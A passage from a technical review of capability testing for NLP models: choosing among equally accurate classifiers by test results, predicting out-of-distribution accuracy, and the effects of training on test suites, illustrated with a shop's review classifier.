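The protection that Abu-Mostafa claimed for hints doesn't extend to a test with a mistaken expectation, because the target fails such a test. For an invariance, the resulting error is easy to bound from below. Suppose the developers require that swapping "fridge" and "thermos" leave the label unchanged, but the swap reverses the true label in reviews that mention the cold, which make up a share c of the test reviews. The model is wrong about one review in every pair where the true labels differ and its answers don't. If it changes its answer in a share r of the pairs, its error rates on the original and the altered reviews therefore add up to at least c − r.

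If c is 10% and the permitted failure rate is 2%, every model that passes has an average error of at least 4% over the two sets of reviews. A perfect classifier would fail 10% of the pairs, so the shop would reject it.

A correct constraint can also hurt if the formula can't express the intended model. Shao and colleagues give the example of land birds photographed on land and water birds photographed on water, with models that look only at the background. Ordinary training needs few photographs to learn that water means water bird, and this rule is always right on such photographs. The developers know that the background doesn't determine the species, so they add a copy of every photograph with the background swapped. Each bird then appears on both land and water with the same label, and a learner that can't tell the copies from the originals loses the only pattern its models could use.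 It can then need more examples than ordinary training by an arbitrarily large factor.

In this theorem, accuracy falls on birds in their usual surroundings. The background rule would have misclassified a duck on a lawn anyway. Shao and colleagues show that a learner can avoid the loss on ordinary photographs if it is given information on which images are originals, so developers who add test cases to their training data have a reason to keep those cases marked.

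## Choosing between models by their capability test results

The simplest use of a capability suite is to choose between trained models, without changing how they are trained. The kitchenware shop runs the suite on its ten equally accurate classifiers and deploys the one with the best results. The suite is worth writing for this purpose only if adding its results to held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on hotel reviews better than held-out accuracy alone.

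Let σ be the standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracies on hotel reviews, and ρ the correlation between those accuracies and the suite scores. If both are roughly normally distributed, picking the best scorer out of n classifiers beats a random pick by an average of

ρ × σ × m_n

where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten classifiers and 2.51 for a hundred. The 50 ResNets that D'Amour and colleagues trained had a σ of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs but only 0.2 on ObjectNet. With ten such models, even a perfect test (ρ = 1) would gain 3.7 points on the pixelated photographs and 0.3 on ObjectNet. With a ρ of 0.3, the gains would be 1.1 and 0.1 points.

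### A hundred sentiment models

Yang and colleagues studied a problem very similar to the shop's. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, changing only the random seed. The models had similar accuracy on that category but different accuracy on ten others, such as films and television. The team also measured each model's accuracy on the eight keyword slices of the validation reviews.

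For each of the ten target categories, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's accuracy there from its accuracy on kitchen products. They then fitted a second formula that also uses the eight slice scores. R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, goes up whenever a formula gets more variables, even useless ones. The team therefore compared the adjusted version,

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

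where n is the number of models and p the number of variables. Suppose that accuracy on kitchen products alone gives an R² of 0.10, which adjusts to 0.09. Eight columns of random numbers would typically raise R² to about 0.17, but the adjusted figure would stay at 0.09. If the slice scores raised R² to 0.30, the adjusted figure would be 0.23.

The slice scores significantly improved the fit for five of the ten categories. Neither random subsets of the validation reviews nor random noise brought a similar improvement. The random subsets are an important control because accuracy on a slice is a kind of held-out accuracy, and eight extra measurements of held-out accuracy might have improved the fit regardless of what the slices contained.

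The improvement tended to be larger for categories further from kitchen products, where distance reflects how easily a classifier can tell reviews from the two categories apart. Yang and colleagues suggest that the slices can add little when a category is close to the source. This is the pattern supporters of capability tests would hope for, though ten categories are few for establishing a trend.

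Some slices were more useful than others. The slice for words that reverse an opinion improved the predictions in 20% of cases by itself, and adding the modality slice ("would have", "could have") improved them further in 40%. Some capabilities were so highly correlated with others that they added little. In some cases, models that were better at a capability generalised worse.

### From a fitted formula to a choice

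All 100 models have the same design, pretrained weights and training data, so the correlation is only shown within one family. A formula fitted to these models may not work for RoBERTa, or for BERT trained on other reviews. The correlation may also exist only because some training runs went better than others. This doesn't matter for choosing among existing models, but it would if the shop started training on the tests, which could raise the slice scores without improving accuracy on other categories.

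A more serious problem is that the formula for film reviews contains ten numbers (a constant, a weight for accuracy on kitchen products and a weight for each slice) that Yang and colleagues fitted to the models' accuracies on labelled film reviews. A developer who had those accuracies would pick the most accurate model without using the formula.

For an unseen category, the developer has to fix the weights in advance. Suppose classifier A is better at negation and B is better at comparisons. The formula for films may put a positive weight on negation and rank A higher, while the formula for books puts a negative weight on it and ranks B higher. Both formulas can fit very well, but neither shows which classifier the shop should use for hotels. The obvious fixed rule is to choose the classifier with the highest average pass rate. This gives every capability the same positive weight, which is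 wrong in the conflicts that the team observed. A fitted R² of 0.25 means that the best possible weighting has a ρ of 0.5 on those models, so a rule chosen beforehand would usually do worse. The experiment is encouraging evidence that capability results contain information about other categories, but Yang and colleagues did not use those results to choose a model.

### Invariance as a predictor

Larger studies have used a graded form of the invariance test. In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) made ten altered copies of each test input and recorded the share that received the most common label. If a model gives eight copies of a review four stars and the other two three stars, it scores 0.8 on that review. They call the average score over all inputs "smoothness". They evaluated 3,222 models, including about 1,900 that were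 each trained to predict star ratings from one of ten categories of Amazon reviews.

The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between smoothness and accuracy, for models trained on one category or genre and tested on another. A τ of 0.8 means that ranking models by smoothness puts 90% of pairs in the right order. The careful alterations remove some words and have a language model fill the gaps plausibly, while the crude ones replace words at random. For comparison, the last column uses the models' own confidence to estimate their accuracy.

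| Task and type of model | Careful alterations | Random replacement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings, convolutional network | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Star ratings, RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Entailment, convolutional network | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

These correlations are high, and a developer could use the ranking without any labels from the new category. But the shop has classifiers with equal held-out accuracy, while the models in this study were deliberately given a wide range of accuracies. The team varied settings such as batch size and dropout, and trained some models on partly random labels, which lower a model's accuracy on every category. Smoothness predicted the RoBERTa models' accuracy on their own training category just as well (0.84), so it may mostly have separated good models from bad ones. Held-out accuracy also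 does that, but Ng and colleagues did not include it as a baseline. When they ranked star-rating models of both types together, the correlation fell to 0.59, below the confidence method's 0.67.

For RoBERTa on star ratings, replacing words at random worked about as well as replacing them with plausible alternatives. In a test on toy reviews, smoothness still had a correlation of about 0.42 with accuracy when the alterations corrupted 85% of each text, which must often have changed the right answer. Smoothness is therefore probably measuring something more general than whether a model ignores irrelevant details. The choice of alterations became important on data less like the training data. On entailment questions drawn from clinical notes, random replacement had almost no correlation with the RoBERTa models' accuracy (0.01), while the two more careful methods of editing text had correlations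 of 0.46 and 0.54. For the convolutional networks, the correlations for those two methods were only about 0.1.

Image classifiers show the same broad pattern. In *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022) compared each model's prediction for a photograph with its prediction for a rotated or greyscale copy. If the predicted class changes, the score is 0. Otherwise it is √(p·p′), where p and p′ are the model's confidence in the two predictions, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. For 150 models and eight test sets, the correlation between rotation scores and accuracy was above 0.9.

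The formula gives higher scores for confidence as well as invariance. When Deng and colleagues used a standard measure of how much a model's output probabilities change, without a bonus for confidence, the correlation was strong on only one of four test sets. Their models also ranged from old networks trained on ImageNet alone to transformers pretrained on hundreds of millions of images, and the extra data improved both invariance and accuracy.

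Predicting accuracy without labels can be much harder when the models are nearly alike. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) scores 50 instances of one radar image classifier by the share of test images whose internal representation lies close to those of the training images. The score correlated significantly with accuracy on only one dataset, where the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.36. This score isn't an invariance test, but the pool of models resembles the shop's more than either of the larger pools does.

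### Agreement between models

In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) selected models and then checked the choice. They assumed that correct models resemble one another more than bad models do, since each bad model is bad in its own way. They trained networks that differed only in the random seed and kept those that did well in the training conditions. For each pair, a program called a verifier searched for the largest disagreement over a whole range of inputs, such as every position of a cart on a longer track. They repeatedly removed the 25% of networks that disagreed most with the others.

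| Task | Networks at the start | Good in the new conditions | Kept | Chance that a random pick of this size is all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 16 | 5 | 3 | 2% |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 16 | 12 | 5 | 18% |
| Controlling internet congestion | 16 | 7 | 3 | 6% |
| Adding two numbers | 10 | 5 | 3 | 8% |

Amir and colleagues kept only good networks on all four tasks, although they also discarded some good ones. Random selection would do this on all four tasks only about once in 59,000 attempts. The last task was easier than it looks because they made up its pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks. In the other three tasks, all the networks had done well in training, and the team hadn't used the new conditions to choose the pool.

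The result shows that a developer can sometimes choose well among apparently equal models without labels from the new distribution. It is less clear that the method would help the shop. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, yet some of the verifier's queries took hours. The method also relies on bad models disagreeing with one another. In the example of the thousand classifiers, the 100 that reverse their answer at every "not" would all agree, and could outvote the 10 that handle negation.

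*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) tested an earlier method for estimating accuracy on unlabelled data from how often pairs of networks agree. The method worked almost perfectly when the data contained no spurious cue. It failed when there was one, because the networks agreed more often than their accuracy warranted, as one would expect if they shared mistakes. A capability test can reveal when models agree on a wrong answer, because a person supplies the expected answers.

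### When held-out accuracy is enough

There is strong evidence that held-out accuracy is often an excellent guide to accuracy on data from outside the training distribution. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on pairs of datasets, one from the training distribution and one from outside it. On many pairs, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when both accuracies were plotted on a probit scale. This scale converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a new collection of similar photographs, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. In tests on small photographs, nearest-neighbour methods from before deep learning lay on the same line as modern networks, and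 more data or longer training moved models along it.

This predicts accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet test set better than invariance does. Deng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.868 between their colour-removal score and accuracy on one version of that set, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.75. The two studies used different models, but the gap is large.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that explains why a line might appear. Each input is a list of d numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around a mean of +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The new distribution Q multiplies the mean by α and the standard deviation by γ, and shifts the mean by β in a random direction Δ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, this gives

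Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation and cos(θ, Δ) measures how closely the shift lines up with what the classifier uses. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so the last term is typically of size 1/√d and all classifiers lie close to one line. If α/γ is 0.7, for example, a classifier with 95% accuracy on P gets about 87.5% on Q, and one with 90% gets about 81.5%.

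In the same equation, two classifiers with equal held-out accuracy have the same first term and can differ only in the last one, so a capability test can help choose between them only if it gives information about that last term. If the shift is unrelated to the cues the classifiers use, no test can help much. The move from kitchenware to hotels does matter for a classifier that relies on "refund", because it changes that cue. A useful capability test would measure something close to cos(θ, Δ), which requires the developers to guess correctly how the new data will differ.

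R² can also make a line look too tight when the choice is among models with nearly equal held-out accuracy, because R² depends on the range of models included. Suppose the accuracies on Q have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale and R² is 0.99. The scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 1.4 percentage points for models near 80%. Choosing among ten classifiers with identical held-out accuracy could gain at most about 2.2 points, and less in practice, since part of the scatter is noise from finite test sets. The shop might gain more by raising held-out accuracy, since going from 90% to 95% in the example above gained six points.

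### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to the linear trend. On Camelyon17, where models detect tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the trend (R² = 0.44), but noise with the same statistical structure as the photographs largely restored it (R² = 0.93), as their theory predicts.

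Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse outside the training distribution. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this on several datasets in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Selecting by held-out accuracy on those datasets will miss the models that do best outside the training distribution.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that memorising wrong labels can produce a reversal. Its experiments use images of digits whose colour is a spurious clue to the label, with some of the training labels made wrong. When models fit these noisy labels exactly, higher accuracy on the training distribution goes with lower accuracy where the colour is less informative. If the labels are clean, or training stops before the models memorise the wrong ones, the two accuracies rise together as usual. The shop's reviews surely contain some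 wrong labels, so it has a reason to watch for memorisation.

More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averages have hidden many reversals. They searched standard out-of-distribution test sets for large subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy tend to be less accurate. For each test set, the table gives the largest subset on which the two accuracies have a correlation of −0.3 or below.

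| Test set | Examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, healthy or not | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1,800 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 710 |
| Tumour tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 944 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 2,980 |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 2,804 |

On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset, which contained a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung. A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlations on models they had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was only weakly positive on the examples that models most often got wrong. The reversals therefore seem real, but the search requires labels and the results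 of hundreds of models, so a developer can't use it to find such a subset in advance. A capability test for a condition that radiologists consider important could cover part of such a subset.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same lead author, derives conditions under which a shift properly tests whether a model relies on spurious cues, and shows that a strong upward line should not appear under those conditions. Most popular benchmarks do have the line, so Salaudeen and colleagues think these benchmarks can't measure the benefit of avoiding spurious cues. Their result makes a tidy line on benchmarks weaker evidence of safety in deployment. But it doesn't establish that real deployments usually resemble the benchmarks without a line, and a developer who faces an ordinary, mild shift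 may still do best to trust held-out accuracy.

### The selection rule as part of the method

Research on domain generalisation, which aims to train models that work on unseen distributions, has shown how much the rule for choosing a model can matter. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, nine training algorithms and three rules for choosing among the resulting models. The first rule tests models on held-out data from the training distributions, the second leaves out each training distribution in turn and tests on it, and the third tests on data from the target distribution. With careful implementation, plain training matched the best specialised algorithms across the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to select a model.

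The third rule is often called an oracle, because a developer facing a new distribution has no labels from it. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a large gap between models chosen on target data and models chosen on training data. According to the paper, versions saved during training often had high validation accuracy but did poorly on the target, probably because the validation data contained the same spurious correlation as the training data.

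The measure used for ranking can also mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows one model through training, tracking its accuracy and its perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the right answers. On familiar data, perplexity and accuracy improved together, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident, including where it was wrong. This is also a reason to be cautious about invariance scores that reward confidence.

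A capability suite would be a fourth selection rule, and it can unintentionally become an oracle. If the shop's developers read 500 labelled hotel reviews, write tests for the mistakes they find there, and then report the chosen classifier's accuracy on the same reviews, they have used the target data to select the model. The regressions of Yang and colleagues similarly relied on target data, since their weights came from the target categories. A fair comparison would fix the suite and the rule for combining its scores before anyone looks at the target data.

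### One test as a guide to another

Choosing a model by a few tests would make more sense if models that did well on those tests also tended to do well on others. To check this, D'Amour and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of stress tests across their 100 BERT models for natural language inference.

Results on two versions of the same test, with sentences from different kinds of text, correlated at around 0.8. Between different tests, the correlations were mostly between −0.3 and 0.5. Results on the negation test correlated at about 0.5 with one version of a test that adds irrelevant words, but at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the antonym test and 0.1 with a test that breaks the link between shared words and entailment. On the damaged ImageNet photographs, none of the correlations between different kinds of damage was clearly different from zero, although with only 50 ResNets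 and 30 BiT models, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

With a correlation of 0.1, picking the best of ten models on negation improves the other capability by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations. Picking by the average score on several tests spreads the gain across them. If eight tests are uncorrelated and equally variable, the average score has a correlation of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with each of them. Picking the best of ten models by that score then gains an average of about 0.54 standard deviations on every test, whereas picking by a single test gains 1.54 on that test and nothing on the other seven. The shop can therefore expect a classifier that is somewhat better on many tests but rarely the best on all of them.

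The weak correlations also make it risky to assume that a suite covers capabilities it doesn't test. If hotel reviews depend on a capability the developers didn't test, choosing the classifier with the best score may be little better than choosing at random. Because the random seed alone can change the results, D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress test as evidence about one trained model rather than about its design or training method. A shop that retrains its classifier every month would have to rerun the whole suite each time.

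## Training on capability tests

If none of the kitchenware shop's ten classifiers handles negation, the shop can add its negation tests to the training data, along with the rest of its suite, including the tests for place names and added complaints. Researchers have trained models on such tests since at least 2019. Doing so nearly always raises the pass rate on similar tests, but its effects on other behaviours and on ordinary data vary widely.

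### From a test to a loss

A model can't be trained directly on the pass rate. Training adjusts each parameter based on whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would help, but a change that small rarely turns a failed test into a passed one, so the pass rate usually stays the same either way. Each type of test therefore needs a loss that falls gradually as the model gets closer to passing. Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote such a loss for each of the three types.

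A classifier can be trained on a labelled test case just as it is on a labelled review. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. "I didn't love the kettle" is negative, so the loss is 1.61 if the classifier gives that label a probability of 20%, and 0.11 if it gives 90%. Some cases in the sentiment suite are neutral, but a two-label classifier has no neutral output, so Luz de Araujo and Roth set the target for these cases to one half for each label.

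For an invariance test, the loss compares the prediction for the original input, ŷ₀, with the prediction for an altered copy, ŷᵢ:

ℓ = −Σ ŷ₀[k] log ŷᵢ[k]

The sum is over the labels k. Suppose the classifier gives the review of the leaking kettle an 8% chance of being positive when the review mentions Leeds, and 56% when it mentions Cardiff. The loss is then 0.80. If the Cardiff version also gets 8%, the loss falls to 0.28. It reaches zero only when both predictions are the same and completely certain, so a classifier that gives every review a 0% chance of being positive has zero loss.

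For a directional test, Luz de Araujo and Roth first measure the size of the violation, ε. If adding a complaint must not make a review more positive, ε is the rise in the probability of "positive", or 0 if there is no rise. The loss is

ℓ = −log(1 − ε)

A review whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 has a loss of 0. If the score rises from 0.30 to 0.45, ε is 0.15 and the loss is 0.16. A rise of 0.8 would give a loss of 1.61.

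The sentiment models learned very little from the directional tests. One test puts "I used to think" in front of a statement and requires the model's confidence not to rise. The models' average confidence on the suite was already 0.97, so it had little room to rise, and the loss was close to zero from the start. Luz de Araujo and Roth also criticise these tests for treating confidence as a measure of how strong an opinion is. A model may be unsure about an ambiguous sentence even if the writer felt strongly.

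### Suite data alone or mixed with ordinary data

Luz de Araujo and Roth used these losses to train BERT models on three tasks. The models classified sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), decided whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, and marked the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage (the SQuAD dataset). The test suites came from CheckList and supplied 35,000 to 103,000 training cases per task.

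Some models were trained on ordinary data and then on the suite alone. Others were trained on a mixture of the two, either from the start or after training on ordinary data. The table shows how plain fine-tuning affected performance on held-out ordinary data, in percent. For reading comprehension, performance is the share of answers that exactly match the reference.

| Training data | Film reviews | Question pairs | Reading comprehension |
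|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.74 | 91.28 | 84.58 |
| Ordinary data, then the suite | 82.34 | 89.36 | 3.82 |
| Mixture | 91.28 | 91.87 | 85.45 |
| Ordinary data, then the mixture | 90.83 | 91.79 | 83.41 |

The film-review figures come from only 436 sentences, so differences of a point or so mean little, but the fall from 84.58 to 3.82 is large enough to matter. Luz de Araujo and Roth looked at the answers and found that some models trained on the suite alone marked the first word of the passage, a full stop, or nothing. They call this a degenerate solution, meaning that the model satisfies the training loss without doing the task.

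The same models had near-perfect scores on the labelled tests, which use short template texts such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." The invariance tests use real SQuAD questions and Wikipedia passages with small changes, such as a typing error. The two kinds of text are easy to distinguish, and the models learned a different rule for each. On template text, they had to fit labels, so they learned to answer the questions. On Wikipedia text, only the invariance loss applied, and always marking the first word satisfies it. Ordinary SQuAD questions also come with Wikipedia text, so the models gave them the same useless answers.

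Mixing in ordinary data, which consists of Wikipedia passages with labelled answers, prevents this shortcut. A model that always marks the first word has a large cross-entropy loss on nearly all of these passages, so the constant answer no longer minimises the total loss.

A sentiment model collapsed in a similar way when its second round of training included invariance and directional tests but no labelled ones. It classified 95% of the film-review sentences as negative, though only 47% were. But it classified only 0.3% of the suite's labelled sentences as negative, though 43% were. The corresponding question-pair model did not collapse, probably because its directional tests do have labels. For example, changing the country in one of two questions makes them non-duplicates.

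The choice of training method also mattered. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried eight methods with each of the three arrangements of data. One was plain fine-tuning. Two discouraged overfitting, either by penalising large parameters more heavily or by randomly switching off more of the network during training. Two more began by training only the final layer, and one of these never trained the other layers. The last three were meant to find rules that hold across several environments, and treated each functionality as an environment. After ordinary training, further training on the suite alone left models with exact-match scores below 4% on SQuAD under five of the eight methods. Scores stayed above 83% under the other three, including the one that trained only the final layer.

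Mixing ordinary data with the suite did not always preserve performance on ordinary held-out data either. The environment-based algorithms did badly with the one-stage mixture, probably because they treated all the ordinary data as one environment among as many as 55, and one of them scored 10.94% on SQuAD. Averaged over all tasks and methods, ordinary held-out performance was 67.5% after training on the suite alone, 76.3% with the one-stage mixture and 88.0% with ordinary data followed by the mixture. Models that never trained on the suite averaged 89.2%.

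### Behaviours left out of training

A classifier trained on 60 sentences of negated praise will probably pass on 60 more from the same template, whether or not it has learned anything general about negation. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore removed one functionality at a time from the training data, trained on the rest, and tested on the one they removed. They then repeated the experiment with whole functionality classes, such as all the negation tests, and with whole test types.

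They combined the suite results with ordinary performance in a single score, the harmonic mean

G = 2 × s_T × s_iid / (s_T + s_iid)

where s_T is the average pass rate on the suite and s_iid is the performance on ordinary held-out data. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that passes 90% of the tests but has an exact-match score of 3.82% gets a G of only 7.3%.

The next table gives G for plain fine-tuning on ordinary data followed by the mixture.

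| Task | No suite training | Seen functionalities | Unseen functionalities | Unseen classes | Unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

G rose by about 20 points for every task on functionalities that the training covered. Most of this gain disappeared when the training data lacked the tested class, and for reading comprehension G fell below its starting point.

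The same contrast between tasks appears across all 24 combinations of data and method. On unseen classes, 20 of the 24 significantly beat the baseline for sentiment analysis, by up to 12.84 points. Seven did for duplicate questions, by up to 2.19 points, and none did for reading comprehension, where the largest gain was 0.51 points. These significance tests account for the choice of test cases but not for the random seed, which alone can change stress-test results considerably.

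Because G combines accuracy with the average pass rate, a higher score can hide a loss in one of them. Plain training on the suite alone raised the sentiment score on unseen classes from 72.9 to 81.0, but accuracy on film reviews fell by nine points. With the best combination for sentiment, film-review accuracy fell only from 91.74% to 90.60%, so the average pass rate on unseen classes must have risen from about 61% to about 81%.

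Even that gain may partly reflect features of the suite other than the behaviours it tests. The film reviews have only two labels, while the suite also has neutral sentences. A model that learns from the other classes to give neutral sentences a probability near one half will also do better on neutral sentences in the unseen class. The suite also contains tweets about airlines, which a model trained on film reviews has not seen. The suites for the other two tasks use the same kinds of answers as the ordinary data and take many of their inputs from it, and the gains on unseen classes for those tasks were small or absent.

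Training on one behaviour can also make a model worse at a related behaviour it hasn't seen. The suite for duplicate questions contains pairs such as "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which are duplicates, and "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which aren't. Because the templates are almost identical, a model trained on only one kind can learn to give that kind's label to every pair of this form, and then it fails every test of the other kind. A model trained on neither kind can't learn this shortcut and may do better.

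The same researchers had earlier found similar results on a different task, hate speech detection. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) took BERT models trained on two collections of tweets labelled for hate speech and trained them further on HateCheck alone. Accuracy rose on functionalities left out of this training. It rose more on left-out groups of people, as expected, since the tests for all seven groups use the same templates. When they left out a whole class of functionalities, accuracy fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

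Performance on ordinary tweets got worse, and a few examples suggest why. One model was given a tweet asking for a scholarship, written with a space between every letter. It rated the tweet 98% likely to be harmless before the extra training and 1% likely afterwards. HateCheck has 173 cases with added spaces, which test whether a model can recognise disguised hate, and all of them are hateful. The model had apparently learned to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate. A test suite can thus create a shortcut that the ordinary data did not contain. Adding harmless sentences with the same spacing might have prevented this one.

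Nearly all these results concern unseen behaviours within a suite, so they don't show whether the training would help with hotel reviews. In the hate-speech experiment, each model also classified tweets from a new population, the collection it hadn't trained on. After training on HateCheck, the models did significantly worse on those tweets as well.

### Inoculation with a few examples

The HateCheck experiment built on a method developed for a different purpose. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) developed it in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to find out why models fail challenge sets, which are collections of inputs built to expose a weakness. The original training data might lack examples of the behaviour, or the model might be unable to learn it. They fine-tuned a trained model on a few challenge examples, then tested it on other challenge examples and on the original test set. If it now did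 well on both, they attributed the failure to the original data. If nothing changed, they attributed it to the model. A third possible outcome was that performance on the original test set fell.

All three outcomes occurred. For two of the challenge sets, training one entailment model on 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the original training data, closed over 90% of the gap without hurting its performance elsewhere. Misspelled sentences stayed difficult no matter how many examples the models trained on. On a test of numerical reasoning, training the same entailment model on 100 examples closed the whole gap, but its performance on ordinary sentences dropped substantially.

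A model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from 100 sentences, and Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation. In 35% of the numerical examples, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of these had the label "neutral". Three rules of this sort were enough to label over 80% of the examples correctly. The quick success on the "negation" set also needs careful interpretation, because its makers created it by adding "and false is not true" to existing sentences. To pass, a model must ignore this phrase, whereas the kitchenware shop wants its classifier to take "not" into account.

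In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested more directly what a model learns from such examples, using a much larger set of number problems built from templates. For instance, "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" implies that it lasted more than 2. A BERT model needed about 10,000 training examples to do well and was nearly perfect after 100,000, as long as the training and test numbers covered the same wide range. By the logic of inoculation, the model could learn the skill, and the problem was in the original data.

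Rozen and colleagues then trained the model on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. It did much better on numbers from the training range. On the other ranges, accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped improving. They suggest that the model mostly memorised pairs of numbers and how they compare. An ordinary test split would have missed this because its numbers would have come from the same range as the training data.

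A second experiment, on sentences such as "I baked him a cake", which means the same as "I baked a cake for him", had a more encouraging result. The model applied what it had learned to verbs it hadn't trained on. It did less well at going from simple sentences to long, complicated ones, and needed complicated training examples to do well on those. So the shop might get more from its negation tests by varying sentence structure than by adding product names.

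Both kinds of training also lowered scores on ordinary entailment questions, by about 2 points for the sentence patterns and up to 6.5 for numbers. Rozen and colleagues suggested training on the old and new data together, as Luz de Araujo and Roth later did. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of reasoning about tables, found the same problem with RoBERTa, a stronger model. Training on 100 to 300 examples raised its scores on the altered examples but lowered them on the original test sets.

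### Testing and repairing in rounds

These experiments used a fixed suite, so nobody wrote new tests for the shortcuts that the training introduced. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) made writing new tests after training a regular step. In its system, AdaTest, a user starts with a few tests on one topic. A language model (GPT-3 in their experiments) proposes many similar ones, and the system runs them and shows the user those that the tested model fails or nearly fails. The user keeps the valid ones, which become examples for the next batch of proposals. When the user has found enough faults, the developers fine-tune the tested model on an equal mixture of these tests and original training data. Then the user searches again, partly to find faults that the fine-tuning has caused.

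Repairs often cause new faults. A sentiment model wrongly rated neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After training on such statements, it often rated strong opinions about immigration as neutral too, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". These errors were found and corrected in the next round.

To compare this loop with ordinary templates, Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired six failing topics in a duplicate-question model and six in a sentiment model. For each topic, they used either 50 CheckList cases or about 42 or 56 tests from three or four rounds of AdaTest. Repairs with CheckList data often broke topics that the model had passed, while AdaTest repairs almost never did. Repairs with tests from a single round of AdaTest also tended to break other topics, so the greater variety of AdaTest's sentences can't fully explain the difference.

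They also tested the repaired models on new data for the same tasks. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The part of DynaSent they used contains sentences from real reviews that were hard for a sentiment model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList cases | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
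| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

This is some of the best evidence that training on tests can help on a new distribution, but such training can also hurt. On PAWS, the model did much worse after training on a few hundred template cases than it did without them. The AdaTest model improved by 9.4 points but was still not far above chance. Both datasets also concentrate on examples that are hard for models, so they resemble capability tests more closely than ordinary new data, such as hotel reviews, would.

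A smaller case study is closer to the shop's situation. A team at a large software company was building a model to recognise tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". The team had already used CheckList to find faults and GPT-3 to write extra training data. One member then spent about three hours on the repair loop. On two newly labelled datasets, from sources that had supplied no training data, the F1 score (which balances missed tasks against false alarms) rose as follows:

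| Training data | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before either addition | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's earlier GPT-3 data | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest data | 77.3 | 76.5 |

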